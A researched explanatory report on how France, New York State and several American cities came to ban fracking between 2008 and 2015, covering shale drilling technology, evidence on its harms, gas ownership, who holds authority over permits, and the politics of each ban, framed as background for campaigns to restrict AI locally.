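# Fracking bans in France, New York and American cities, and what they suggest for AI pause campaigns

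## What is fracking, and who has the power to forbid it?

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, is a way of getting oil and gas out of rock so dense that little would flow from it otherwise. A crew pumps fluid and sand down a well at high pressure to crack the rock, and oil or gas flows out through the cracks. The oil industry has used the technique since the 1940s. It became a political issue in the 2000s, when American companies began using it on a large scale in shale, a dense rock that lies under many states, including places with no history of drilling.

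Between 2010 and 2014, campaigners won bans on fracking in France, New York State and a number of American cities. State courts and legislatures later overturned many of the city bans. This history now interests people who want to restrict AI one jurisdiction at a time, as in the 2026 votes against data centers. What an anti-fracking campaign could win depended heavily on who owned the gas and which government issued the permits.

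### How a shale well works

In an ordinary gas field, the gas sits in connected pores and flows fairly easily to a well. The Department of Energy's *Natural Gas from Shale* (2013) compares these connected pores to a kitchen sponge. Shale also has gas in its pores, but they barely connect, so a plain vertical well drains very little of it.

The crew clears a pad, sets up a rig and drills straight down for thousands of feet, past the aquifers that supply drinking water. They line the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pump cement around it to keep gas and fluids out of the groundwater. The drill begins to turn just above the shale, and the well then runs sideways inside it. The curve has a radius of about a quarter of a mile, according to Stanford Understand Energy's *Drilling, Completing, and Producing from Oil and Natural Gas Wells*. Because shale layers are thin but wide, a horizontal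 well can stay inside one for 5,000 feet or more, while a vertical well passes through it, as the U.S. Energy Information Administration explained in *Technology drives natural gas production growth from shale gas formations* (2011).

The crew then fractures the rock, following a sequence described by the Energy Institute, a professional body for energy engineers. They lower a tool that punches holes in the pipe, remove it, and pump in water, sand and chemicals at high enough pressure to split the rock. They do this in stages, working backwards along the horizontal section. The cracks can extend several hundred feet from the well, according to *The Process of Hydraulic Fracturing*, a guide from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator. Sand grains lodge in the cracks and keep them open once the pressure drops. One well can take from 500,000 to more than 10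 million gallons of water, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing and Safe Drinking Water Act Regulatory Issues*.

When the pumps stop, pressure in the rock pushes part of the fluid back up, along with salty water that can contain metals and naturally radioactive material. Operators hold this wastewater in tanks or pits. They treat or reuse some of it and inject much of it into a separate disposal well. The crew then cleans out the production well, lowers in the tubing that will carry the gas, fits a wellhead and measures the flow.

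Companies had both fracturing and horizontal drilling long before shale became profitable. *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* (Wang and Krupnick, 2013) traces the change to the Barnett shale around Fort Worth, Texas, where Mitchell Energy, an independent company, had lost money on shale for years. In 1997 its engineers began testing a fluid that was mostly water, with little sand, in place of a thick gel. Another company had already used this "slick water" method in a different rock. The method cut the cost of fracturing, which had been nearly half the cost of a Barnett well, by about half.

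Mitchell still drilled almost only vertical wells. Devon Energy bought the company in January 2002 and drilled five horizontal wells that year. The three in easier rock initially produced gas at more than 3.5 times the rate of Mitchell's recent vertical wells. Once the production figures became public in July 2003, 25 other operators applied to drill more than 100 horizontal wells between them. A horizontal well cost more, but the extra gas was worth more than the added cost, especially at the higher prices of the time. Gas sold for about $2 per thousand cubic feet at the wellhead in 1998 and 1999, and for more than $5 for most of 2003 to 2008.

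Shale's share of American gas production rose from 1.6% in 2000 to 23.1% in 2010, and output kept climbing during the years of the bans. The boom also brought rigs into towns such as Fort Worth and, from 2007, onto the grounds of the Dallas-Fort Worth airport.

### What opponents and supporters claimed

Opponents named five main harms: polluted water, dirty air, earthquakes, heavy traffic and damage to the climate. The evidence for them is uneven.

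EPA scientists concluded in *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* in December 2016 that fracking can affect drinking water under some circumstances, such as large spills, leaking wells or unlined wastewater pits. They could not estimate how often this happens nationally. The cracks are unlikely to be the cause, because thousands of feet of rock usually separate the shale from the aquifer. The Congressional Research Service reported that where regulators did find contamination, they typically traced it to bad casing and cement, other problems in running the well, or accidents at the surface. Part of the dispute is therefore over what "fracking" means. Engineers use the word for the pumping step alone, while many opponents mean the whole operation, from the well pad to the wastewater disposal well. The opponents have a case if the word is used in their broader sense. *Bridging single‐species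 research and mixture reality* summarizes work in which Shaheen and colleagues analyzed about 7,000 groundwater samples from Pennsylvania and found hotspots where methane and chloride rose with each additional well. This correlation does not show that any particular well leaked.

In *The human health effects of unconventional oil and gas development (UOGD)*, Aker, Friesen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 52 epidemiological studies. Of the 24 that looked at births, 22 reported at least one significant harmful association, such as low birth weight or preterm birth. The pattern is hard to dismiss, but the count somewhat overstates it, because a study qualified if any one of its measures reached statistical significance, and the reviewers did not grade the studies for bias. In *Regional Impacts of Unconventional Oil and Gas Operations on Ozone*, Hu, Maji and colleagues (2026) modelled the pollution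 and estimated that the industry adds about 1 part per billion to the ozone that the average American breathes (the federal limit is 70), with substantial local additions of toxic pollutants.

Oil and gas operations do cause earthquakes, but few come from fracturing itself. In Oklahoma, the state with the most human-caused earthquakes, 2% of them are linked to fracturing and wastewater disposal causes the rest, according to the US Geological Survey's *Does fracking cause earthquakes?* Regulators can reduce this harm without a ban. Oklahoma's regulator ordered cuts in disposal volumes in March 2015, and earthquake rates fell after disposal declined, according to *Causal inference for spatiotemporal point processes in the presence of outcome spillover* (2026).

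Fracking brings traffic because each site needs so much water, sand and equipment. Aker and colleagues list diesel trucks among the sources of air pollution, but they left road accidents out of their review, so it offers no evidence for or against the claim that the trucks made roads more dangerous.

The climate argument against fracking is about leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas, which traps about 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over 20 years. Evan Sherwin and colleagues used aircraft measurements to estimate that about 3% of the gas escapes in six American producing regions, compared with an official figure of 1%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks* (2024). Satellite data released in 2026 also put emissions above official estimates, by 50% on average. But in the Appalachian Basin, which includes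 the shale under Pennsylvania and New York, the loss was only 0.6% of marketed gas, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. The national figures therefore overstate this harm in those two states.

Supporters of fracking promised jobs, royalties, cheaper gas and less coal. *France*, a legal survey by Martor (2012) with later updates, records that a French parliamentary commission put the potential at 100,000 jobs in July 2013. France never produced shale gas, so the number remained a forecast. Royalties are certain, but they go only to people who own the gas under a producing well. The promise of cheaper gas has good support. Wang and Krupnick conclude that the extra shale production eventually drove American gas prices down.

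Cheap gas also sped up the closure of coal plants and lowered carbon emissions from power generation, according to *Where the Shale Gas Revolution Came From*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors technological answers to environmental problems. Escaped methane reduces the climate benefit by an amount that depends on the leak rate, which varies widely between basins.

### Who owns the gas

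In much of the United States, private owners hold the mineral rights, meaning legal ownership of what lies underground. These rights can be separated from the surface, so a farmer can sell a field and keep the gas beneath it. A company that wants to drill leases the mineral rights and pays the owner a royalty, a share of what the gas sells for. American shale development took place essentially in areas of private ownership, and Wang and Krupnick count this among the causes of the boom. Companies that moved early could lease large areas cheaply and profit as the leases gained value. They also had to drill quickly, because they would lose a lease if they drilled nothing within a few years.

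This arrangement splits communities, because some residents receive checks while neighbors without mineral rights get the noise and the trucks. It also means that a ban faces local opponents with money at stake. Mineral owners may sue, arguing that the ban is a taking, a government act that deprives someone of property and requires compensation.

In France, by contrast, a mine has no private owner (Chailleux, Merlin and Gunzburger, 2018, *Unconventional oil and gas in France*). At the time of the first shale permits, the state could license exploration without asking the local government or the landowner. According to Martor, mayors learned of a permit only when the company announced the start of work, and then pinned a notice to the board outside the town hall. Landowners could receive compensation for the use of their land but nothing for the gas, and most of the tax revenue went to the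 central government. A village near a proposed well therefore had little to gain from it, and few residents had a financial reason to speak up for the company.

### Who can say no

In the United States, federal, state, county and city governments share authority over drilling. The federal government could have taken a large role in regulating fracking. The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 requires EPA to regulate the injection of fluids underground, which fracking involves. But EPA held that the law covered only wells whose main purpose was injection, not wells drilled to produce gas.

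An environmental group challenged that reading in a case about the fracturing of coal seams in Alabama, and in 1997 a federal appeals court agreed. EPA declined to follow the ruling outside that court's territory in the Southeast (Hall 2022, *Regulation of Hydraulic Fracturing Under the Safe Drinking Water Act*). The agency then studied coal-seam fracturing and reported in 2004 that the risk was small except where companies used diesel fuel.

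In 2005, Congress largely exempted fracking from the federal drinking-water law. The Energy Policy Act changed the definition of underground injection to exclude fracturing fluids "other than diesel fuels." EPA had hardly begun to regulate fracking, so the act mostly made permanent a gap that already existed, just before the boom made it important. Later bills to close the gap failed. Wells that dispose of wastewater still fall under the drinking-water law, although most producing states run that program themselves.

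As a result, a company fracturing an ordinary well on private land needed no federal drinking-water permit, so EPA could not stop it by refusing one. The company did need a drilling permit from the state. States had managed oil and gas for decades before the shale boom, and they set the rules on matters such as casing and cement. Campaigners who wanted to stop fracking across a large area had to persuade a governor, a legislature or a state agency.

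A campaigner could ask for a ban, which forbids an activity with no end date, or a moratorium, which halts it temporarily, usually while officials study it or write rules for it. A French law of July 2011 bans fracking for oil and gas throughout the country. New York put large-scale fracking on hold in 2008 while the state reviewed the risks, then announced a ban in December 2014 and made it official in June 2015.

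Counties and cities have less secure powers. They commonly use zoning to control what people may build and where, but that authority comes from the state. Many states grant their cities home rule, the power to govern their own affairs under the state's constitution or laws. Voters in Longmont, Colorado, a home-rule city, added a fracking ban to the city charter in 2012. A state can still override a city through preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's rule. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking inside the city limits in November 2014, and within seven months the Texas legislature passed a law removing the city's power to do so. Where state law is less explicit, courts have to decide whether it allows a local ban, and courts in different states have reached different conclusions.

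## How did France come to ban fracking in 2011?

France banned fracking nationally in July 2011, sixteen months after it granted its first shale gas licenses in March 2010. For the first nine of those months there was no campaign against it. Opponents held their first public meeting in December 2010, and by the end of June 2011 both houses of parliament had voted for a ban.

### Licenses that nobody noticed

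In March 2010 the environment minister, Jean-Louis Borloo, issued three licenses to explore for shale gas in southeastern France. *The public debate in France* (Etchanchu) lists them as Montélimar, Villeneuve-de-Berg and Nant. The oil company Total held the Montélimar license, which covered about 4,300 square kilometers according to *Beyond the Fracking Ban in France* (Weile, 2014). Schuepbach Energy, a small exploration company working with the French utility GDF Suez, held the other two.

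Borloo consulted nobody locally; because the state controlled the subsoil, he didn't have to. The state's official journal published the licenses, but Chailleux and colleagues found that elected officials and environmental groups paid them little attention.

The procedure made the licenses look harmless. A license gave a company the exclusive right to search an area. The company needed a separate authorization to drill there, and officials would look at the effects of fracking only at that stage. Before granting a license, they checked only the company's technical and financial capacity, as the next environment minister acknowledged in a 2011 debate in the lower house of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2011). Only about one exploration in ten succeeds, so neither the companies nor the licensing office saw a reason to explain anything to the public.

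Engineers in both government and industry also thought of fracking as an old technique, and it had caused no trouble in France so far. The Canadian company Encana had run fracturing tests in the southeast in 2006. Companies had also tested fracturing in the Paris basin, where the state issued shale oil licenses in 2008. None of this drew protests. The few press articles before December 2010 were mostly favorable and cited the American boom.

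### From one meeting to a national campaign

José Bové, a Green member of the European Parliament known for fighting genetically modified crops, held the first public meeting on 20 December 2010. It took place in a village in the Larzac, a plateau partly covered by one of the three licenses. The Larzac was famous in France for its resistance to state projects in the 1970s, so Bové could call on people who already knew each other and knew how to organize.

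In January he launched a petition for an immediate moratorium and the cancellation of the licenses, and about 100,000 people signed it within three months. The petition cited France's climate commitments and environmental damage in the United States, as well as the government's failure to tell local residents before granting the licenses. Some local politicians who joined the campaign shared that last grievance.

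Meetings spread to most of the hundreds of towns in the licensed areas. Activists put the total attendance in the Ardèche, one of the departments concerned, at 45,000. Organizers usually showed *Gasland*, an American documentary about the harms of fracking. More than a hundred local groups, known as *collectifs*, formed to carry on the work, according to Chailleux and Moyson's *The French ban on hydraulic fracturing and the attempts to reverse it*.

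The groups' arguments appealed to people with many different concerns. Farmers worried about water, mayors about the landscape and tourism, and residents about pollution. A hydrogeologist in Montpellier argued that the region's underground had too many faults and cavities for safe gas wells. Campaigners rejected shale gas with the slogan "not here, not anywhere," which made it hard to dismiss them as people who just wanted the wells put somewhere else. But Chailleux and Moyson report that coordinating such a broad alliance was difficult. Some members wanted to end all oil and gas production, while others would have settled for a proper study of the risks.

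Local councils joined the opposition. Some mayors restricted heavy trucks on municipal roads or refused to supply water, while others exceeded their legal authority by passing bylaws that banned fracking outright. In the Assemblée nationale (2011) debate of 21 June, the environment minister counted about fifty municipal bans and resolutions. These local actions were valuable mostly as publicity. Chailleux and colleagues found that each one produced another article in the regional press, repeating the case against shale gas and the demand to cancel the licenses.

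On 26 February, between 10,000 and 20,000 people marched in Villeneuve-de-Berg. By then the protest had reached the Paris basin, where people were less concerned about scenery because the land was already farmed intensively and had small oil wells. But the licensed areas there supplied drinking water to about 10 million people and included the home districts of leaders of the ruling conservative party, the UMP.

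The government had already begun to retreat. Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, who had succeeded Borloo as environment minister, called his licenses an error. On 10 February she and the industry minister, Éric Besson, met the license holders. Her ministry later described the outcome in its reply to a deputy's written question, the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 118071*. The gas companies would not drill or do other fieldwork until the government had drawn its conclusions from an official study. The oil companies would not drill wells until the study's interim report, or fracture any until the government had considered the final report.

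According to the ministry, it agreed on a postponement with the companies and the licenses remained valid, although some accounts, including Etchanchu's, say that the minister suspended them. The licenses' continued validity helps to explain why the postponement did not calm opponents. On 13 April the prime minister, François Fillon, told parliament that the licenses had to be cancelled.

### Why the industry hardly resisted

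Most of what we know about the industry's side comes from two studies. Chailleux and colleagues used press coverage from 2008 to 2013, official reports and 25 interviews with people involved in the dispute, but could not interview ministers or chief executives. Chailleux and Moyson used 486 articles from three national newspapers and 24 interviews. Sébastien Chailleux worked on both studies and recorded the interviews for the second, so they probably share much of their evidence and should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

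Their explanation starts in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when Total, Shell and other large companies sold French licenses to smaller firms because the remaining fields looked unprofitable. Domestic wells came to supply only about 1% of the oil France used, and refiners and fuel distributors gained control of the trade association, UFIP. The small exploration companies that arrived in the 2000s had little reason to join it, so they had no lobby.

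The license holders also wanted different things. Lundin wanted nothing to do with shale. Vermilion dropped its shale projects to keep protesters away from its ordinary oil wells. Total had taken its license mainly to learn how to combine fracking with horizontal drilling, so it had fairly little money at stake. Only two small companies had strong interests in shale, Schuepbach for gas and Toreador for oil, and both hoped to prove the resource was there and then sell their licenses to a bigger company. A drillers' association wrote open letters to the government, but the press hardly mentioned them.

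The office that had granted the licenses was also poorly placed to defend them. It had moved from the industry ministry to the ecology ministry, where producing more oil and gas was not a priority. Its staff had to explain their work to each new director. The Corps des Mines, an elite body of state engineers with members throughout the ministries, had lost interest in mines and oil.

All this explains why companies were silent in public, but they still had some influence. Chailleux and colleagues also counted whom the official inquiries heard. When two deputies prepared the parliamentary report on the ban, they heard 25 participants, of whom 72% were companies and trade associations and none were local committees or environmental groups. The industry used this access to protect conventional drilling, which the final law left alone as long as it did not involve fracking.

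### Five bills and an argument about wording

Between 24 March and 13 April, members of the two houses introduced five similar bills. According to Kosciusko-Morizet, more than 400 members had signed them. Christian Jacob introduced the bill that became law. He led the UMP in the lower house and represented Seine-et-Marne, an area with shale oil licenses. The Socialists had already secured a debate on their own bill for 12 May. The government scheduled Jacob's for 10 May and fast-tracked it, and the Socialists withdrew theirs.

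Elections to the Senate were due in September 2011, with presidential and parliamentary elections the following spring. Martine Billard, a left-wing deputy, told the Assembly that the UMP would never have hurried without the coming elections. She was an opponent of the UMP, but the timing and Jacob's district make the charge plausible. Chailleux and Moyson also find it plausible, but admit they have no evidence to prove it.

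In its haste, parliament acted before its advisers had finished. The official study's interim report in April had recommended allowing limited, strictly controlled fracking for research and deciding on production after two or three years. A separate parliamentary inquiry was due to report on 8 June. Serge Grouard, the UMP chairman of the committee handling the bill, supported it but complained to the Assemblée nationale that voting first was not good parliamentary work.

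Jacob's original text would have banned exploring for and producing "unconventional" oil and gas, a loose label for oil and gas that do not flow easily, such as those in shale, and cancelled every license for them. On 4 May the committee rewrote it to ban fracking instead. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2011), the minutes of that meeting, records the reasons given by the two deputies in charge, Michel Havard of the UMP and Jean-Paul Chanteguet, a Socialist. French law did not define "unconventional," and the licenses did not specify what kind of oil or gas the company was looking for or how it would extract it.

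Whether a project was classed as unconventional also didn't show whether it used fracturing. In the north, a company called Gazonor was pumping gas out of old coal mines, which counted as unconventional but involved no fracturing. Elsewhere, companies sometimes fractured conventional wells to get more out of them. The ministry had a list of unconventional projects, but Havard told the Assembly that it included the harmless coal-gas licenses and omitted one at Pontarlier, whose holder had mentioned looking for shale gas.

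Yves Cochet, a Green deputy, objected that the problem was the gas itself, because burning it would release the same carbon however companies extracted it. He said that if "unconventional" was too vague, parliament could write "shale" or "source rock," the term the government's inspectors had used. He also rejected the claim that the state could not tell what license holders were planning. He compared a license to a building permit, which fits on one page but follows a detailed application. Germinal Peiro, a Socialist, added that companies might crack the same shale with compressed air or gelled propane and stay within the law.

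The majority responded mainly with legal arguments. Havard argued that the state could not arbitrarily take back a right it had granted, and that a vague law would encourage companies to challenge it in court. Kosciusko-Morizet said nobody wanted to pay oil companies large sums in compensation. Her critics thought the sums would be small, because the companies had permission only to explore and had barely begun.

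The critics had the stronger case about the paperwork. By mid-June one of the UMP's own deputies, Pierre Morel-A-L'Huissier, had used France's access-to-documents procedure to see the files. In a joint committee of the two houses, the Socialist Pascal Terrasse said that the files showed the planned techniques, openly or by implication, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Havard and Houel, 2011). Havard responded by citing the need for a solid legal basis. Chailleux and colleagues side with the government on that point, concluding that banning the technique was the only legal way to cancel the licenses without exposing the state to claims from the companies.

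The wording made less practical difference than the debate suggested. Chailleux and Moyson point out that fracking was the only profitable way to produce shale gas, so banning it stopped the whole shale industry. The left objected to the wording because a future invention could reopen the question without any change in the law.

### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 11 May by 287 votes to 186 (Robertson 2011, *France votes to ban fracing*). In June the Senate added an amendment by Claude Biwer that would have allowed experiments with fracking. The joint committee removed this exception from the ban itself and put a weaker version elsewhere in the bill. The Assembly approved the compromise on 21 June, and the Senate gave final approval on 30 June by 176 votes to 151.

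All the parties had come out against fracking by then, so these margins make it look far more popular in parliament than it was. According to Scientific American's *France becomes first country to ban extraction of natural gas by fracking*, the conservative majority voted for the bill and the opposition voted against it, with the Socialists voting no because it did not go far enough. They wanted a ban on extracting shale gas by any method, immediate cancellation of the licenses, and public consultation before the state issued new ones. The members most open to shale gas, such as Biwer, voted for the bill.

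### What the law says

President Nicolas Sarkozy signed the law on 13 July. The full text, *LOI n° 2011-835 du 13 juillet 2011* (Journal officiel, 2011), has only four articles.

Article 1 of the law bans exploring for or producing oil or gas anywhere in France by drilling followed by hydraulic fracturing of the rock. The ban covers conventional deposits as well as shale. The law does not define hydraulic fracturing.

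The article is based on the Environment Charter of 2004, which is part of the French constitution, and on the principle of preventive and corrective action in the environmental code. The committee's version, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Interdiction de la fracturation hydraulique*, had also named the precautionary principle. Prevention applies to known risks, while precaution lets a government act against grave and irreversible harm that science has not yet confirmed. The final law drops the explicit reference to precaution, but the Charter it cites contains the principle, and Kosciusko-Morizet kept describing the ban as an application of it.

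Article 2 set up a national commission to assess the risks of fracking and of alternative techniques. Its members were to include a deputy, a senator, and representatives of the state, local governments, associations, workers and employers. The commission could also publish an opinion on the conditions for experiments done solely for scientific research and under public control, but it could not authorize them. Havard told the joint committee that any experiment would need parliament's approval. The commission never functioned, partly because opponents of fracking thought they had too few seats on it and refused to take part.

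Article 3 gave every holder of an existing oil or gas exploration license two months to report which techniques it was using or considering, and the government had to publish the reports. A company would lose its license if it sent no report, or if its report mentioned any actual or possible use of fracking. The government had to publish a list of cancelled licenses within three months of the law's enactment. Fracking without declaring it carried a penalty of a €75,000 fine and a year in prison.

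Article 4 requires the government to report to parliament every year on extraction techniques, what is known about underground oil and gas, the conditions for research experiments, and any changes the law might need. Together, Articles 2 and 4 left room for research, which supporters of shale gas later relied on to argue for test wells. Opponents saw this as a way around the ban. Peiro complained that the last article prepared the conditions for doing what the first prohibited.

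### Which licenses the government cancelled

In October 2011 the government cancelled the three shale gas licenses granted in March 2010. Schuepbach was the only company to declare that it would use fracking, so it automatically lost its licenses for Nant and Villeneuve-de-Berg. Total promised in its report to obey the law and look for conventional gas at Montélimar, but Kosciusko-Morizet did not find the report credible and cancelled that license too. This was a bolder step, because Article 3 of the law provides for cancellation only when a report is missing or mentions fracking.

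The other 61 licenses in Weile's count remained valid, including all the shale oil licenses in the Paris basin. Their holders could keep looking for oil as long as they did not fracture the rock. In November the ministry told parliament that nobody in France now had permission to explore for shale oil or gas by fracking. This was accurate, but the campaigners had asked for more, and many of them distrusted companies that had applied for shale licenses and now said they wanted to look for conventional oil.

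### How much gas was at stake

No company had drilled for shale gas in France before the ban, so every figure for the country's resources is an estimate from geology. The largest figures are for gas in place, which is all the gas in the rock, and most of it would stay there even if companies drilled freely. Chailleux and Moyson cite 727 trillion cubic feet, from data the U.S. Energy Information Administration published in 2013. The same data include an estimate of 118 billion barrels of shale oil in the ground. The agency's 2011 assessment ranked France second in Europe, behind Poland.

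Weile, citing the agency's 2013 data, gives a much lower total of 5 trillion cubic meters and says companies might recover 20 to 30% of it. But 5 trillion cubic meters is about 177 trillion cubic feet, or 24% of the gas in place, so Weile most likely mislabeled the recoverable part as the total.

French officials gave a more cautious estimate for gas, a tenth as large. Their interim report of April 2011 put the technically exploitable gas in the south at 500 billion cubic meters, or about 18 trillion cubic feet. For the Paris basin, they suggested 100 million cubic meters of oil, roughly 630 million barrels. Cochet told the Assembly that even these numbers were guesswork. The companies could have tested them only by fracturing some wells.

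## How did New York get from a pause in 2008 to a ban in 2014?

New York took nearly seven years to ban fracking, compared with seven months in France, and its legislature never voted for a ban during that time. In July 2008 Governor David Paterson ordered a new study of the environmental effects of gas drilling. State officials issued no permits for large-scale fracking during the study, and when they finished it in June 2015, they prohibited the practice.

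### How an unfinished study stopped the drilling

The American gas industry began with a well in New York in 1821, according to *Fracking Report Concludes More Health Studies Are Needed* (Fazio and Strell, 2015). The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the state's drilling permits, relied on a general study of environmental effects from 1992 that covered vertical wells and smaller fracturing jobs. By 2008 companies wanted to drill sideways through the Marcellus shale, 7,000 to 9,000 feet below the southern part of the state, and to use far more water.

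On 23 July 2008, Paterson signed a bill that simplified permits for such wells by standardizing well spacing. He also told DEC to update the 1992 study. He still hoped drilling would bring jobs and tax revenue upstate, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Governor Paterson Signs Bill Updating Oil and Gas Drilling Law* (2008). By then, DEC had received three applications.

Nobody called the order a moratorium. Judith Enck, the governor's deputy secretary for the environment, told ProPublica (2008), an investigative news organization, that it "does not necessarily freeze drilling." Tom West, a lobbyist for the gas companies, hoped they could drill some exploration wells during the study, which could take 12 months. He doubted the industry would wait, because its leases ran out in about five years.

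DEC held the permits back anyway. It published a first draft in September 2009, and many public comments complained that it had neglected problems including leaking gas, waste disposal and traffic. By December 2010, about 58 applications were waiting.

The legislature voted that year to halt new drilling permits until May 2011. Paterson vetoed the bill on 11 December because it would also have stopped ordinary vertical wells. In a statement carried by WGXC, a local radio station, he called the legislature's moratorium "principally symbolic." He instead issued an executive order that barred high-volume fracking in horizontal wells until DEC had finished its study, and until July 2011 at the earliest.

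The order was also fairly symbolic. Pete Grannis, whom Paterson had recently fired as head of DEC, described it as "more of a political cover" in ProPublica's *Executive Order Suspending Fracking Brings Little Change* (2010). DEC had already stopped issuing these permits and did not expect its next draft before mid-2011. This may be why writers disagree about when the moratorium began. The environmental magazine Grist dates it to 2008, Waging Nonviolence's *Environmental movement scores huge victory with New York fracking ban* to 2009, and the legal site JD Supra to 2010.

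The pause lasted because DEC would not approve a well without a finished study and had no deadline for finishing it. A moratorium passed by the legislature would have expired unless members voted to extend it, but DEC could extend its study just by taking an objection seriously. Opponents therefore gained time whenever they found a gap in a draft, while the companies' leases got closer to expiring.

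Landowners who wanted to lease their gas tried to force DEC to finish its fracking study. The Joint Landowners Coalition of New York, which claimed 70,000 members, backed one lawsuit, and the trustee of Norse Energy, a bankrupt gas company, brought another, according to the Associated Press' *Court dismisses challenges to NY fracking review* (2014). A state judge dismissed both in July 2014. The plaintiffs had no right to sue because New York law required them to face some environmental injury and they had only lost money, according to Babst Calland's *New York Court Dismisses Suits Seeking to Compel State's Environmental Impact Statement* (2014).

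### The request for a health review

Andrew Cuomo became governor in January 2011. DEC published revised drafts that July and September, along with proposed rules for drillers. Its staff were still planning for an industry, expecting 1,700 to 2,500 well applications in a peak year and development that could last 30 years. *Cuomo On Fracking*, by Riverkeeper, an environmental group that opposed drilling, says the administration suggested a pilot program with a few test wells. Grist reported that Cuomo considered allowing fracking in 2012 but backed off under pressure from activists.

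Opponents then demanded an independent study of the health effects. On 20 September 2012 Joseph Martens, the head of DEC, refused, arguing that the government could not hand its decision to outsiders. Instead, he asked the state health commissioner, Nirav Shah, to check DEC's work with advice from outside experts. Rochester City Newspaper's *DEC commissioner won't agree to independent health study of fracking* (2012) printed his full statement. Martens thought a lawsuit was nearly certain whatever DEC decided, so he wanted the most defensible record possible.

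Two weeks later, in Common Dreams' *No NY Fracking* (2012), the coalition New Yorkers Against Fracking objected to the in-house review, calling a quick, ad hoc review unacceptable. It insisted on researchers with no ties to the gas industry or to agencies run by political appointees, but the in-house review became the official basis for the ban.

In February 2013 Shah asked for more time. He wanted to see three outside studies, none due before 2015, according to the Sierra Club's *To Frack or Not to Frack* (2013). As a result, DEC missed its deadline and its proposed rules expired. Martens said DEC could still issue permits if Shah found its work adequate, according to the public broadcaster WMHT's *Health commissioner tells DEC fracking review needs more time*.

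The delay also gave officials time to learn more about fracking. In 2008 they had told reporters that it had never polluted a water supply. Over the next six years, Pennsylvania landowners just across the state line dealt with one case of contaminated water after another, and regulators there tightened their rules. When the ban came, ProPublica concluded that this greater knowledge had reduced enthusiasm for drilling in New York. Sandra Steingraber, a scientist who helped lead the campaign, counted about 60 peer-reviewed studies of fracking in 2012 and more than 400 in 2014.

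### The campaign

The coalition New Yorkers Against Fracking pressed for a complete ban. The wider movement included lawyers, doctors, celebrities such as the actor Mark Ruffalo, and residents who took buses before dawn to rallies in Albany, the state capital.

Much of the work took place in small towns, where lawyers helped local boards use zoning to keep drilling out. Waging Nonviolence counted 172 towns that had done so by December 2014 and reported that local bans had closed 63% of the state's shale to drilling. The 63% may include land that the state itself planned to keep off limits, since Martens cited the local and state restrictions together.

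The town campaigns gave scientists and doctors an audience. In *How We Banned Fracking in New York*, Steingraber describes a group of them giving slide presentations in church basements, school gyms and Rotary Clubs on Friday nights and Sunday afternoons. Town board members attended. The scientists also taught people how to write comments that DEC would have to take seriously. Their "30 Days of Fracking Regs" drive explained the proposed rules step by step, and Steingraber says the movement sent in 204,000 comments. DEC received just over 260,000 comments on all its drafts and rules, so if both numbers are right, campaigners supplied more than three-quarters of them.

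Activists also followed Cuomo to his public events, a tactic called birddogging. He called them by far the state's most prevalent protest group. When he arrived at one event and saw no protesters, his daughter joked that she and Cuomo must have come to the wrong place.

Steingraber was speaking at a victory party, where one would expect her to credit every rally and phone call. Tanya Heikkila and Chris Weible, who study the politics of fracking, offer a more detached view in The Conversation's *Fracking resolution in New York* (2014). In fall 2013 they surveyed politically active New Yorkers from government, industry and other groups, and found far fewer moderates than in similar surveys in Colorado and Texas. They also found that although the industry may have had money, its opponents were better organized, better connected and more active.

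### What voters thought

Before the ban, the campaign never had a majority in the main statewide polls. Quinnipiac University repeatedly asked voters between 2011 and 2014 whether companies should drill in the Marcellus for the economic benefits or stay out because of the environmental impact (Quinnipiac University, 2013; Quinnipiac University's June 2013 poll; Quinnipiac University, *Little Love for Recreational Marijuana in New York*, 2014). Siena College Research Institute asked whether DEC should let fracking go ahead in parts of upstate New York (*NY and Southern Tier Voters Nearly Evenly Divided on Fracking*, 2013). Barclay Damon's *Support for hydraulic fracturing in NY dropping according to new polling* (2013) and Siena College Research Institute (2014) report two later Siena polls.

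| Date | Poll | For drilling | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | Quinnipiac University | 47% | 42% |
| September 2012 | Quinnipiac University | 45% | 41% |
| February 2013 | Siena College Research Institute | 40% | 40% |
| March 2013 | Quinnipiac University | 39% | 46% |
| June 2013 | Quinnipiac University | 46% | 44% |
| September 2013 | Siena, reported by Barclay Damon | 37% | 45% |
| August 2014 | Quinnipiac University | 43% | 48% |
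| December 2014 | Siena College Research Institute | 35% | 38% |

Opinion moved against drilling, but slowly and with reversals. Opponents had two advantages that these totals don't show. They felt more strongly than supporters in the February 2013 Siena poll, and they led in the areas where companies wanted to drill. Siena College Research Institute's *Southern Tier, Hudson Valley Oppose Fracking 51 to 35%* (2014) found a clear majority against fracking in those areas in July 2014, even though most voters there expected it to create jobs.

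Polls showed much more support for the ban once Cuomo had acted. Quinnipiac University's *New York State Voters Approve Cuomo Fracking Ban* (2014), published on 22 December, three days after Siena's near-tie, found that voters approved of his decision by 55% to 25%. A Siena poll in January found support of about two to one, and the pollster, Steven Greenberg, told the Associated Press (2015) that he could not explain the change. It may partly reflect the questions, since choosing between jobs and the environment is different from judging a decision that the governor has already made on his health commissioner's advice. Whatever the cause, the polls had not found a majority for a ban before Cuomo made his decision.

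### What the Health Department concluded

Howard Zucker, the acting health commissioner, presented the review at a cabinet meeting on 17 December 2014. He said he would not let his own family live in a community with fracking. Martens then announced that he would prohibit high-volume fracking "at this time."

Zucker's staff had spent about 4,500 hours on the review. They read published research, consulted three outside public health experts and talked to officials in nearly all the states with large-scale fracking. They did no health study of their own, and Fazio and Strell point out that the review did not cover all of the published literature.

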